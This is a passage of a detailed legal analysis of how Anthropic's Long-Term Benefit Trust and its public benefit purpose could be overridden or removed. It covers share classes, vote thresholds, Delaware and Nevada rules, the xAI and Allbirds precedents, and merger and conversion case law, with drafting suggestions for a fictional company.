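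Turnout also matters. If the rule counts all outstanding votes and the founders need 70 percent of Class A, they would have to win 87 percent of the votes cast at 80 percent turnout. Below about 70 percent turnout, they would fail even if every vote cast went their way. NVIDIA's supermajority proposal in 2025 drew about 66 percent. The founders' ordinary shares would presumably always vote, as would those of some large early investors, so turnout at Anthropic might be higher. But the founders could not count on Class A to help them remove the trust, which is another reason to think a separate employee vote would be the more practical route.

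The founders act through their LLC, and a majority of those still in it can decide how to vote the Class F share. While all seven remain, four people can therefore direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow Class A's, so an 85 percent override would need 85 percent of Class A even if everybody voted. A founder who wants to protect the trust only has to prevent four of the other six from agreeing to vote for an override.

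### Changing the trust through a merger

The trust has little direct say over a merger. Its Class T share has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, which ordinarily include a sale or merger of the company. If the usual majority rule applied, the founders could approve a merger with the votes of their Class F shares alone.

The trust's protection comes before the stockholder vote, because the board must first approve a merger agreement and four directors chosen by the trust can refuse. The pre-IPO charter required advance notice of large stock transfers and of the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. loops took this notice to be meant to let the trust intervene through its directors. It is of little use if the trust has a vacant seat or its directors side with management.

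For firmer protection, a drafter should give the Class T holder a separate vote on any merger that would alter or cancel its share, and on any transaction that would move the business elsewhere but leave the share intact. The S-1's cover lists no such votes.

### What happens when Class F lapses

Five of the seven founders must leave the LLC to trigger Class F's 90-day sunset. The test is based on LLC membership rather than employment at Anthropic, so the founders' agreement determines whether a founder who resigns from the company still counts as a member.

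The founders' control passes to fewer people before it ends. When three founders remain, two form a majority and could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. They would have the same voting power as the original seven, although they might own a much smaller part of the company. Neither issuing new stock nor giving away ordinary shares dilutes Class F.

Once the share lapses, Class A holders have the whole general vote and can elect the three directors that the trust does not choose, though Anthropic has arranged for this to happen slowly. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so stockholders will vote on about a third of the seats each year. If one of the stockholders' three seats falls in each group, an investor who controls the general vote will need three annual meetings to fill them all, and will still have only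 three of the seven directors.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after this point. That seems right on the numbers alone, because an 85 percent override would need 85 percent of Class A, instead of 70 percent plus the founders, and ordinary turnout could be too low to reach that. But the lapse also removes the founders' veto. If the override required less than 85 percent, such as two-thirds of the general vote, a group of large funds might be able to reach that threshold for the first time.

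If an override names Class F, the documents should state what happens when that class disappears. Suppose the override requires the founders and the employees to agree. Without Class F, the employees could act alone, the Class A holders could take the founders' place, or nobody could override the trust at all.

The staggered terms could also hamper the trust. By default, Delaware lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, which usually means serious misconduct. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a trust that disagreed with its directors would have to wait for their terms to end. The S-1 describes the trust as having the power to elect and remove its directors. To react quickly to a threat, the trustees need to keep that power after the change to three-year terms.

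According to the S-1, Anthropic's plans for losing the Class T share itself are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A permanent trust would not need such plans, which suggests that Anthropic still thinks it or its stockholders may one day want to replace the trust.

### How the trust has filled its seats

The trust has been slow to use its right to elect directors. According to Longterm Wiki, it could elect a majority of the five-member board from November 2024, but at that point it had chosen only one director, the technology executive Jay Kreps. It added the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 and the former White House official Chris Liddell in February 2026, bringing its appointees to three about fifteen months after it gained the right to elect a majority.

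By then the board was growing to seven, and three directors were no longer a majority. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April. Kreps resigned in May, and the seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to loops. From February to early October, the trust therefore had all four of its directors in place for at most seven weeks.

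Some of this delay is excusable, because good directors are hard to find and candidates for an AI company's board often have conflicts of interest. Kreps left, loops presumed, because of such a conflict. But the vacancy lasted while Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' new powers and prepared to go public, and a majority chosen by the trust might have wanted a say in those decisions.

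The trust has also had vacancies. Two of the original trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, and their places stayed empty for some time. Anthropic announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, but he was not among the four trustees that Lichtenberg listed in October 2026. Two of those four, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined that June and October. The other two were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

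The trustees are accomplished, but half were new to the job when the company went public. The S-1 describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but nobody on Lichtenberg's list is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body seems fair. The trustees may well notice a breach of procedure, but they would probably depend on staff or outside experts to tell them that a technical decision has weakened the company's mission.

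Under the original arrangement, the trustees could request any information or resources reasonably needed for the trust's purpose, though Anthropic could withhold customer secrets or refuse clearly excessive requests. They also advise the board and management. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A company that helps choose its overseers every time is likely to end up with people it finds agreeable, even without a veto.

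### Is the trust powerless?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism, was published before any of the documents were public. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If the threshold for such a vote were low, or a few friendly stockholders could meet it, they could override the trustees or abolish the trust the first time the trustees acted against their wishes.

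The designers argue that an untested body needs a failsafe. No electorate can vote the trustees out, and they might become careless, fall out with one another or come under the influence of someone with an agenda. They might also appoint directors who ruin the company without making AI any safer. Morley and colleagues call the trust a "modest experiment", which it would be reckless to make irreversible.

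AI Lab Watch mostly objects to stockholders being the ones who operate the failsafe. They share a financial interest, so 85 percent of them could agree that the trustees had made a terrible mistake when the decision was only expensive, and the vote would look the same whether or not they were right. A high threshold helps much less when the voters would all make money from the same change than when their interests differ.

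Giving employees a vote would partly meet this objection, since they have reasons besides money to care about what the company does. Requiring the founders' agreement is harder to defend. Anthropic created the trust to give directors some accountability beyond the stockholders, as *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions those directors are supposed to oversee. Requiring the founders' consent to an override would let them protect the trust from investors, but if they needed only their own employees to join them, they could also threaten the trust when its directors tried to overrule management.

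The trust can elect and remove four of seven directors, so critics who call it "powerless" overstate their case. A majority of the board can replace the chief executive, turn down a merger and refuse to propose a charter amendment. It can do any of these at a meeting, before any stockholder vote. The critics' argument is stronger for a long dispute. If the founders wanted to fight back and the employees agreed with them, the trust might win the first board vote and then lose its power to elect directors.

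The possibility of an override can affect trustees' choices even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect the founders and staff to remove them for appointing an awkward director may choose an agreeable one. Outsiders would then see no conflict, just as they would if the company were behaving well. Filling vacancies quickly, choosing directors with a record of disagreeing with management and publishing the reasons for appointments would be better evidence of independence than a lack of conflict.

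## Dropping or rewriting the public benefit purpose

If Anthropic lost the trust, its only remaining mission lock would be its purpose clause. Delaware's default rules let a company delete or rewrite that clause by ordinary charter amendment. Delaware used to require much more than that, and Nevada still does.

### How Delaware lowered the vote

A Delaware company is a PBC because its charter's heading identifies it as one and its purpose clause names at least one specific public benefit. If it deletes both, it becomes an ordinary corporation. The Delaware Code's current PBC law, *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires no special vote for this, so the general rule for charter amendments applies.

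Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which created the PBC in 2013, a company could become a PBC only if holders of 90 percent of every class of stock agreed, including classes that normally had no vote. Leaving PBC status or rewording the benefit took two-thirds of every class. People sometimes mistake the 90 percent figure for the original threshold for leaving. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, dates the two later cuts to August 2015 and July 2020.

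| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to leave, or to reword the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 to July 2015 | 90% of every class, including non-voting stock | Two-thirds of every class, including non-voting stock |
| August 2015 to July 2020 | Two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote | Two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote |
| Since July 2020 | A majority of the stock entitled to vote | A majority of the stock entitled to vote |

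The rule for leaving public benefit status changed substantially in 2015, although the threshold stayed at two-thirds. The version in force until 2020, in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), no longer counted each class of stock separately and excluded non-voting stock.

At Quillon, the fictional developer with four classes of stock, the 2013 rule would have let the founders, the staff, the investors and the cloud supplier each stop the company from dropping its mission, because each group held its own class. After August 2015, only the founders, or the investors acting together, had the votes to block this. Since July 2020, the founders and staff have been able to approve it with their 55 percent, even if the others object.

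The synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) describes the lower vote for conversions and mergers but gives no reason for it. It also doesn't mention that the bill would remove the two-thirds vote required to reword a public benefit.

A law firm's commentary on JD Supra suggests that Delaware changed its law in 2020 partly because appraisal rights may have deterred companies from becoming PBCs. These rights let stockholders who opposed the conversion demand that the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. The 2020 law removed them. Stockholders who opposed giving up PBC status had never had appraisal rights, so Delaware's early rules were stricter about imposing a mission on investors than about taking one away. The vote required to leave probably fell as a side effect of making PBCs easier to create.

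### Nevada's stricter rule

Nevada still requires a benefit corporation to get two-thirds of the votes in each class or series before it can end its status or add, change or delete a specific benefit. This includes any class that the company's own documents give no vote. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* uses the term "minimum status vote" for this approval, and also requires it for a merger that would end the status and for a sale of substantially all the company's property outside the normal course of business. The company can raise the threshold but not lower it.

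Nevada's rule would be valuable to a trust that holds a special share. Deleting a mission probably doesn't trigger a class vote in Delaware, but in Nevada the holder of the only share in a class could block the deletion. If Anthropic were a Nevada company with the same five classes of stock, the trust could veto the loss of the company's benefit status without any special drafting.

The founders could also block the change through their Class F share, as could the employees if enough of them agreed. Amazon and Google might each be able to block it alone, since each appears to own more than a third of Class N. These vetoes could help or hurt the mission, depending on the proposal. The same vote would apply to an amendment that made a vague benefit more precise, so a supplier that disliked a stricter safety commitment could block it.

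### xAI ends its status

xAI passed through Nevada's stricter process within about a year of its founding. Musk incorporated the company there as a benefit corporation in 2023. The Decoder reported its purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The phrase comes from Nevada's own definition of a general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. It would suit a bakery as well as an AI developer, and it gave the directors no particular instruction about the safety of AI.

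Under the statute, a company must assess its performance against a standard developed by an independent body, but it can do this itself, without an audit. It must send the resulting report to its stockholders and post it on its public website, with confidential information removed. The Decoder also wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance every year, which is more than the statute requires.

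xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status by May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC found and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarises. The change required approval from two-thirds of every class of shares. As a private company, xAI did not have to publish the vote count, but the threshold evidently did not stop the change. A class vote protects a mission only if the holders of at least one class want to keep it.

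The timing suggests that xAI may have ended its benefit corporation status to avoid reporting. Nevada gives a benefit corporation 120 days after its financial year ends to send out its benefit report, unless it sends the report with another annual report. If xAI's financial year followed the calendar, the deadline was the end of April 2024, close to when the company ended its status. xAI never published a report, according to a summary on Dailymotion of CNBC's story. This doesn't prove that it left to avoid reporting, since a company preparing to raise money can have other reasons to simplify its legal form.

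xAI seems not to have announced that it had dropped its benefit-corporation status, and Nevada's benefit-corporation law does not require an announcement. Hardly anyone noticed until at least a year later, when the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uncovered the filings and accused xAI of using the status for publicity before abandoning it.

During that year Musk was suing OpenAI. The lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission and sought to block its conversion to a for-profit company, according to a CNBC report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer still described xAI in court filings as a public benefit corporation, apparently unaware that it had dropped that status. Fortune (2025) made the same mistake that month when it listed Anthropic and xAI as AI companies that had chosen to be public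 benefit corporations.

The only public notice was therefore the amendment on file with the state. The missing report was another clue, but a very young company might not have written one yet. Anyone relying on a private company's benefit status needs to check the state's records periodically, because people can go on believing the company has the status after it has dropped it.

The early exit also affected two later deals. xAI merged with Musk's social network X some months after ending the status, and SpaceX has since absorbed xAI. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended the status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of stock. Musk might have won those votes comfortably, but dropping the status first, while nobody outside was watching, removed that requirement from both deals.

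### Allbirds asks its stockholders

A listed company cannot drop its public benefit purpose so quietly. The shoe company Allbirds was a Delaware PBC with environmental conservation as its stated benefit. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business to American Exchange Group for $39 million, about 1 percent of the company's 2021 market value. On 15 April it announced that it had secured $50 million in financing to rent out computing power for AI and planned to rename itself NewBird AI. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that Allbirds had asked stockholders to remove the environmental benefit from its charter.

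Allbirds' *Schedule 14A* (2026), sent to stockholders on 8 May, said the new business would be "less focused" on environmental conservation. The amendment needed two-thirds of all outstanding votes, more than the majority that Delaware law now requires by default.

In the vote on 3 June, Allbirds reported 26,898,660 votes for the amendment, 28,038 against and 8,315 abstentions. Its outstanding shares carried about 31.6 million votes, so 85 percent of all possible votes were in favour. NVIDIA's 2025 proposal to remove its supermajority rules, which sounds far more popular, reached only 66 percent.

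The difference was who held the votes. Each Class B share in Allbirds carried ten votes, so Class B made up 29 percent of the shares but had 80 percent of the votes. Its holders could meet the two-thirds threshold alone. If they all voted in favour, fewer than a quarter of the Class A shares, held by ordinary investors, did so. A requirement for two-thirds of each class might therefore have defeated the amendment.

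The order of the decisions also made refusal unattractive. By the time a board asks stockholders to delete a purpose, it may already have made the purpose awkward to keep. At the same meeting, Allbirds stockholders voted on selling the shoe business, which needed only a majority, and the sale contract barred the company from competing in that business. The two proposals did not depend on each other, so stockholders could have approved the sale and kept the environmental purpose, but they would then have owned a computing company with a mission written for a shoe company.

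The public had seven weeks' notice of the vote, and nearly four weeks to read the full explanation, so there was time to object publicly. But anyone who bought shares on hearing the news could not vote them, because the record date, 13 April, was two days before the announcement.

Such votes have been rare, partly because there are few listed PBCs. Dammann counted nineteen that were or had been listed by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies set up to make acquisitions. The first, the university operator Laureate Education, went public in February 2017. It held no vote on dropping PBC status at its annual meetings from 2021 to 2023.

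Some companies have instead adopted a public benefit purpose. Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, was already listed when it became a PBC in early 2021, a few months after Delaware lowered the required vote to a majority. Under the original 2013 rule, it would have needed approval from 90 percent of every class of stock, which a widely held company would struggle to reach even with no organised opposition. The lower threshold made it realistic for an established company to adopt a mission, but also made the mission equally easy to drop.

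### Keeping the status and changing the words

A PBC that wants more freedom can rewrite its public benefit and remain a PBC, so anyone who checks only its legal status will miss the change. Delaware defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. Technological and economic effects both count, so an AI developer could replace a commitment to preventing catastrophic accidents with one to making AI widely available and still satisfy the law.

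A company could also keep its original public benefit and add another, such as wide access alongside safety. Directors would then have to balance both, and a decision that was hard to defend on safety grounds might be easy to defend on access grounds. A rule that only restricts deleting a benefit would not prevent this.

Anthropic has rewritten its clause once. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared the company's charters from 2021 to 2024. The earliest committed Anthropic to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version that Willison saw uses "the long term benefit of humanity" instead, and the company's 2026 registration statement has essentially the same wording.

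The new wording changed a legal duty, because a PBC's directors must balance whatever benefit the charter names with other interests. The wording is arguably better suited to a company worried about dangerous AI. Under the 2021 clause, directors could have treated technological progress as a good in itself. The later clause gives them grounds to give up some progress now to avoid future harm. But both are so broad that it is hard to think of a serious business decision that one would allow and the other forbid. For example, directors could decide that releasing a model early serves humanity's long-term benefit if they believe a less careful rival would otherwise lead the field.

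A more detailed clause might have tied Anthropic to obsolete safety measures, because its founders could not have predicted in 2021 which ones would matter five years later. But a company has little reason to rewrite a vague clause that permits nearly everything, and outsiders can enforce little in it. The fact that Anthropic has not amended its clause since the early change is therefore weak evidence that its commitment has remained the same.

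OpenAI's best-known changes of wording appeared in the mission descriptions on the public tax returns it must file each year as a nonprofit. In the early returns, OpenAI included sharing its plans and capabilities openly, but it later left this out. In its 2023 return, it described building AI that safely benefits humanity, without being constrained by a need to make money for investors. In the 2024 return, it dropped "safely" and the part about money, and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

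Critics had good reason to notice the change in OpenAI's tax filing, because how an organisation describes itself can reveal its priorities. But a summary on a tax form does not amend a charter, so OpenAI's directors had the same duties after the filing as before it, unless the governing documents also changed. A company can also alter its charter and leave the mission statement on its website untouched. Someone tracking a legal commitment should compare successive charters and use the other documents as clues about where to look.

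A PBC can also weaken its reporting promises without losing its status. Delaware requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. A charter or bylaws can require more frequent reports, publication or certification by an outside body. Until 2020, removing such a requirement from the charter took two-thirds of the votes, as rewording the benefit did. Now it takes a majority by default, and a board with the power to amend the bylaws can remove a requirement from them on its own. Anthropic reports publicly every year, which Delaware doesn't require, so how easily it could stop depends on where the company has written down that promise.

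### How much protection goes with the status

When a PBC drops its public benefit purpose, its directors lose a balancing duty that was easy to meet. Under the Delaware Code, they meet it if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some reasonable person could approve. They owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Dammann points out that neglecting the public benefit often causes stockholders no financial loss, so they have no financial damages to claim.

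A PBC's board can put profit first in most decisions as long as it considers the alternatives and has a sensible explanation. Dropping PBC status would hardly change how such a board behaves. xAI's supporters could fairly say that a general commitment to society and the environment had not constrained the company.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status matters more to directors who want to put the mission first. Delaware law is widely thought to let directors of an ordinary company protect other people only when doing so is consistent with stockholders' long-term wealth. If an ordinary company's board delayed a new model by six months for safety tests, at a cost of $2 billion, the directors would have to argue that an accident could cost stockholders even more. Courts usually defer to such business judgments, so the argument would often succeed. It is weakest when the harm would fall mainly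 on outsiders and the company might never have to pay for it, which is the kind of harm a safety mission is supposed to prevent. A PBC's directors can defend the delay as a reasonable balance even if stockholders never recover the money.

Losing public benefit status removes legal protection from directors who would use it to act for the public, but removes very little that could have forced other directors to do so. The purpose clause therefore matters more to Anthropic's trust than its vague wording suggests. The trust can choose directors who care about safety, but once elected they have the same legal duties as any other director. If Anthropic became an ordinary corporation, the trust would still have its four seats, but the directors in them would find it riskier to reject a profitable plan on the public's behalf.

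Under Delaware's default rule, those four directors would also be the main obstacle to the change. If even one of them joined the board's other three directors in proposing the amendment, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough to approve it, unless Anthropic's charter requires more.

Drafters can make the duty stronger. In Delaware, directors who fail to balance the required interests are not normally treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally if they had no conflict of interest. The charter can provide otherwise, which would expose them to more serious claims. Nevada lets a company declare that a specific benefit takes priority over the other interests its directors consider. Dammann found that listed PBCs varied widely in how far their charters reinforced their commitments, and that companies advised by more experienced law firms tended to do more. Some weak charters may therefore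 reflect the lawyers' inexperience rather than a plan to abandon the mission, though the clause is just as easy to remove either way.

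## Merging, converting or moving the company to another state

A company can get a new charter without amending the old one, either by merging into another company and taking on that company's charter, or by converting into a company of another state with a newly written charter. Delaware has separate voting rules for amendments, mergers and conversions, so a clause that protects a mission against amendment may not protect it against a merger or conversion.

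Lawyers call the principle behind this "independent legal significance." If a company follows the rules for one kind of transaction, a court will not strike the transaction down merely because the rules for another kind would have forbidden the same result. The classic examples concern preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for dividends. In 1936 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a company amend its charter to wipe out dividends it already owed to preferred stockholders. In 1940 the court let another company do this through a merger. Judge Fioravanti (2024) drew on both cases in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* to decide a dispute over a company's move to Nevada.

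### How a special share disappears in a merger

Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, the board of each merging company adopts a merger agreement and declares it advisable. The agreement states which company will survive, what its charter will contain and what the holders of each class will get for their shares. They may get cash or shares in the survivor or another company. The agreement can also simply cancel shares.

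All stockholders, including those with non-voting stock, must get at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. The merger passes if the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote approve it. The statute gives no class a separate vote, even if the merger treats that class badly. When the merger takes effect, the non-surviving company ceases to exist and its charter no longer applies.

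The surviving company can be an empty subsidiary, or shell. A board can create one and announce a merger into it the next day, as Avatex did in 1998. The shell takes over the old company's business, stockholders and name. Customers would notice no change, but any special share not included in the shell's charter would be gone.

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) get no extra protection here. Delaware's PBC statute once required a special vote on some mergers that ended a company's benefit status, but the current version does not. Its only remaining merger rule stops nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with PBCs.

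Delaware allows some mergers without a stockholder vote, but they are poorly suited to removing a special share. For example, a board can place a new holding company above the existing company without a vote, but the holding company must have essentially the same charter and the same directors, and every share must become one with identical rights. Legislators seem to have foreseen that boards might otherwise use this kind of merger to rewrite their charters. These conditions don't apply to a merger that stockholders approve.

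### Warner and Avatex

In 1989 the publisher Time had bought about half of Warner Communications' common stock and planned to acquire the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. Chris-Craft Industries and its subsidiary BHC owned all of Warner's Series B preferred stock, which the merger would turn into a new kind of Time preferred stock. Warner's charter barred it from amending, altering or repealing any provision in a way that harmed the Series B, unless two-thirds of that series agreed. Chris-Craft argued that this clause gave it a vote on the merger.

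Allen (1989), in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, ruled that it did not, even assuming that the merger would harm Chris-Craft. Warner's charter would change only to remove terms for stock that no longer existed. The harm would come from the exchange of shares, which the merger statute authorised without a charter amendment. A second clause in the charter required a vote to "alter or change" the preferred stock's rights, without mentioning the charter. Allen read that narrowly too, because it closely followed the wording of the statutory class vote on amendments. Another clause expressly gave the Series B a vote on certain mergers, so the drafters evidently knew how to write a merger vote.

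Avatex was in poor financial health, and its preferred stockholders claimed all its remaining value. Its board proposed a cruder merger, into a shell called Xetava. The merger would have turned the preferred stock into about 73 percent of Xetava's common stock and given the other 27 percent to Avatex's common stockholders. Avatex's charter contained a clause much like Warner's, but it required two-thirds of one series of preferred stock to approve any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

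A lower court followed *Warner* and found that the preferred stockholders had no vote, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed because of the added words. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Veasey (1998) focused on "consolidation", a transaction in which a new company replaces all the original ones. A consolidation cannot amend a surviving company's charter, because none of the original companies survives. Including the word therefore made sense only if the drafters meant to cover a charter that disappears with its company. Avatex's charter would disappear this way, and the court counted that as a repeal.

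Veasey also explained to future drafters which wording gives holders a vote on a merger. A right to vote on "amendment, alteration or repeal" does not. If the clause adds "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", holders can vote on a merger that removes their protections and harms them. A right to vote on any merger is broader still.

Courts have since held drafters closely to this guidance, as the later cases that Fioravanti reviewed show. In a 1992 case, the words "or otherwise" were not enough by themselves, because the clause never mentioned mergers. In 1999 the delivery company UPS put a new parent above itself, and its stockholders exchanged their shares for shares in the parent, which had a different charter. UPS's old charter required a supermajority vote to amend one of its provisions. That charter remained in force, unamended, in what was now a subsidiary, where it no longer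 protected the stockholders. The court held that the supermajority rule did not apply.

Professional investors have made the same mistake. Business Law Today describes a case in which a merger at Juniper Financial turned the venture capital firm Benchmark's preferred stock into a junior series with weaker rights. Benchmark had negotiated the right to vote on harmful changes to its stock, but the clauses did not clearly cover mergers, and in 2002 the court refused to give Benchmark a vote.

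The *Avatex* wording still leaves a gap for mission locks. The preferred stockholders in that case conceded that they would have no vote on a merger that paid them cash or gave them the same security in a new company. They were investors, so cash would at least have been the kind of thing they wanted. But a trust might hold a veto share, which has little or no economic value and whose holder must consent to specified changes. Cashing out that share would leave the trust with a small sum and no power. The court did not rule on the point the stockholders conceded, but a drafter would be unwise to leave it for a court to decide.

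### Converting into a company of another state

Reincorporation means moving a company's legal home to another state or country. Delaware companies used to do this by merging into a shell company in the new state, which could raise doubts about their taxes and about whether their contracts carried over. Since 1999 they have been able to convert directly, keeping their property, contracts and debts. Delaware treats a converted company as the same company before and after the move.

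For the first 23 years, a conversion needed the consent of the holders of all outstanding shares, including non-voting stock. A trust with a single special share could therefore block a conversion, but so could any other shareholder, which made conversion impractical for widely held companies. In 2022 legislators reduced the requirement to a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, the same as for a merger. This removed the trust's veto over direct conversions, though a board with majority support could already have avoided that veto by merging the company into an out-of-state shell.

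Delaware made the same change in 2023 for companies moving outside the United States, according to Greenberg Traurig (2023). The 2026 amendments to Delaware's corporation law, which Richards, Layton & Finger summarise, did not change the votes required for mergers and conversions.

Stockholders who oppose a conversion can no longer veto it, but they can demand a court-set price for their shares. This appraisal right has an exception that depends on whether the shares have a ready market, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. Appraisal may help an investor, but not a trust whose share has almost no financial value.

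If a company was incorporated before 1 August 2022, the law treats any charter clause that restricts mergers as also restricting conversions, unless the charter says otherwise. Anthropic was formed in 2021, so any merger restriction in its charter would also cover conversions. The rule applies to separate agreements with stockholders only if they were in effect by 1 August 2022, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's 2023 trust agreement. A company formed today has to mention conversions in the clause itself to restrict them.

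The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, is an example of how much a charter's wording can matter. Its charter required two-thirds of all votes to amend or repeal certain articles, or to adopt anything inconsistent with them. In September 2024 its board proposed converting to a Nevada company whose charter would conflict with some of those articles. The chief executive, Jeff Green, held about 49 percent of the votes. Under the two-thirds rule he would have needed about 35 percent of the other shareholders' votes, but under the ordinary majority rule he needed only about 2 percent.

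A stockholder, Stephen Gunderson, argued that replacing a charter plainly repeals it. Fioravanti ruled that the two-thirds clause applied only to charter amendments, so a majority was enough for the conversion. Gunderson had conceded that a merger with the same result would have needed only a majority, which made it hard to explain why a conversion should need more. Morris James reports that he did not appeal and that the company moved to Nevada.

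Many people who read that charter without knowing the case law would probably have agreed with Gunderson. The best defence of the ruling is that courts have applied the rule consistently since 1989, and drafters can avoid it by adding a few words. Under the ruling, a two-thirds requirement that covers only amendments to the purpose clause protects a mission lock no better than a simple majority would. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent would meet the default vote for a conversion, so the directors chosen by the trust would be the main obstacle, as they would be in a merger.

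### A 60 percent holder and a veto share

Suppose that Quillon, the fictional AI developer, was incorporated in 2024 and has issued a single veto share to a purpose trust. The share has no dividend, no general vote and no power to elect directors. Quillon's charter contains this clause:

> The Corporation shall not amend, alter or repeal Article III (Public Benefit) or this Article without the written consent of the holder of the Veto Share.

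A fund called Tarn wants to drop Quillon's mission. It buys all the shares held by Quillon's investors and staff, which gives it 120 million of the 200 million votes, or 60 percent. It elects a friendly board, which proposes a charter amendment to remove the veto share. Tarn can win the general vote alone, but the clause also requires the trust's consent. Even without the clause, the trust could block the amendment through the statutory class vote, which Seitz (2024) set out in a case about Fox and Snap.

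Tarn's directors then try a merger.

1. They create Quillon Two, a Delaware shell whose charter has no mission and no veto share.
2. The two boards agree to merge Quillon into Quillon Two. Each ordinary share becomes an equivalent share in the shell, and the veto share becomes a right to $100.
3. Quillon sends all its stockholders 20 days' notice of a meeting.
4. The merger needs just over 100 million votes, and Tarn casts 120 million in favour.
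5. Quillon files the merger with the state. Its old charter lapses, and Quillon Two renames itself Quillon.

The trust has no vote at any stage. Nor does the cloud supplier, although it owns 36 percent of the company. Tarn could also convert Quillon into a Nevada company with the same 120 million votes. To prevent all this, the original charter should have contained something closer to this clause:

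> Without the prior written consent of the holder of the Veto Share, the Corporation shall not, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, domestication or otherwise: (a) amend, alter, repeal or replace Article III or this Article; (b) convert, exchange, redeem or cancel the Veto Share, for cash or any other consideration; or (c) complete a transaction that leaves the Corporation's successor, or any new parent, without an identical Article III and an identical Veto Share belonging to the same holder.

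The opening words extend the *Avatex* language to conversions and to moves abroad, which Delaware's statute calls domestications. Paragraph (b) covers the cash payment, and paragraph (c) covers a new parent company like the one UPS created. Tarn could still elect Quillon's board and win the merger vote, but it could not complete the merger without the trust's consent.

| What Tarn tries | Original clause | Original clause plus "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Full revised clause |
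|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | Trust can block | Trust can block | Trust can block |
| Merger that turns the veto share into common stock | No veto | Trust can block | Trust can block |
| Merger that pays cash for the veto share | No veto | Uncertain | Trust can block |
| Conversion to a Nevada company | No veto | Uncertain | Trust can block |
| New parent with a different charter | No veto | Uncertain | Trust can block |

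Tarn could not avoid the revised clause by first deleting it, because paragraph (a) protects the clause as well as the mission. The trust needs to hear about a proposed merger in time to go to court. The 20 days' notice that Delaware requires is short for part-time trustees, so the charter could also require the company to notify the trust before the board votes.

### When a court will review a controller's move

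A transaction can still be challenged in court after it wins the vote. Delaware's courts ask whether directors had the legal power to act and then whether they used it fairly. They usually apply the business judgment rule, deferring to informed directors who have no conflict of interest. If a controlling stockholder gets a significant benefit that the others do not share, the courts may instead require the defendants to prove that both the process and the terms were fair. This is called entire fairness review, and it makes it hard for defendants to win early.

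In *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court decided which test applies when a controlled company moves to Nevada. Gregory Maffei had 43 percent of the votes in Liberty TripAdvisor, which had 56 percent of the votes in the travel company Tripadvisor but only about 21 percent of its value. In 2023 the boards of both companies proposed converting to Nevada corporations. They told stockholders that Nevada law would give directors and officers more protection from liability.

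Two stockholders sued in April 2023 to stop the moves. Both proposals passed in June. Assuming that Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor voted all their shares in favour, only 30.4 percent of Liberty TripAdvisor's minority stockholders and 5.4 percent of Tripadvisor's supported the moves.

The lower court let the case proceed under the entire fairness standard. It compared directors to an insurer, which benefits from policy terms that make claims harder to bring, even if nobody has had an accident yet. On this view, Maffei and the directors gained protection from future lawsuits at the other stockholders' expense.

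In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision and applied the business judgment rule. The stockholders had not identified any existing legal claim the move would weaken or any particular deal it would help Maffei complete. The court thought protection against lawsuits that might never arise was too speculative to count as a material benefit. It distinguished *Harris v. Harris*, a 2023 case in which a merger to move a company to New Jersey would have stopped stockholders from suing over past conduct.

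The lower court's insurance analogy is hard to dismiss, since the boards cited lower liability as a reason to move. But the Supreme Court's rule gives companies a clearer test, and judges don't have to put a value on another state's laws.

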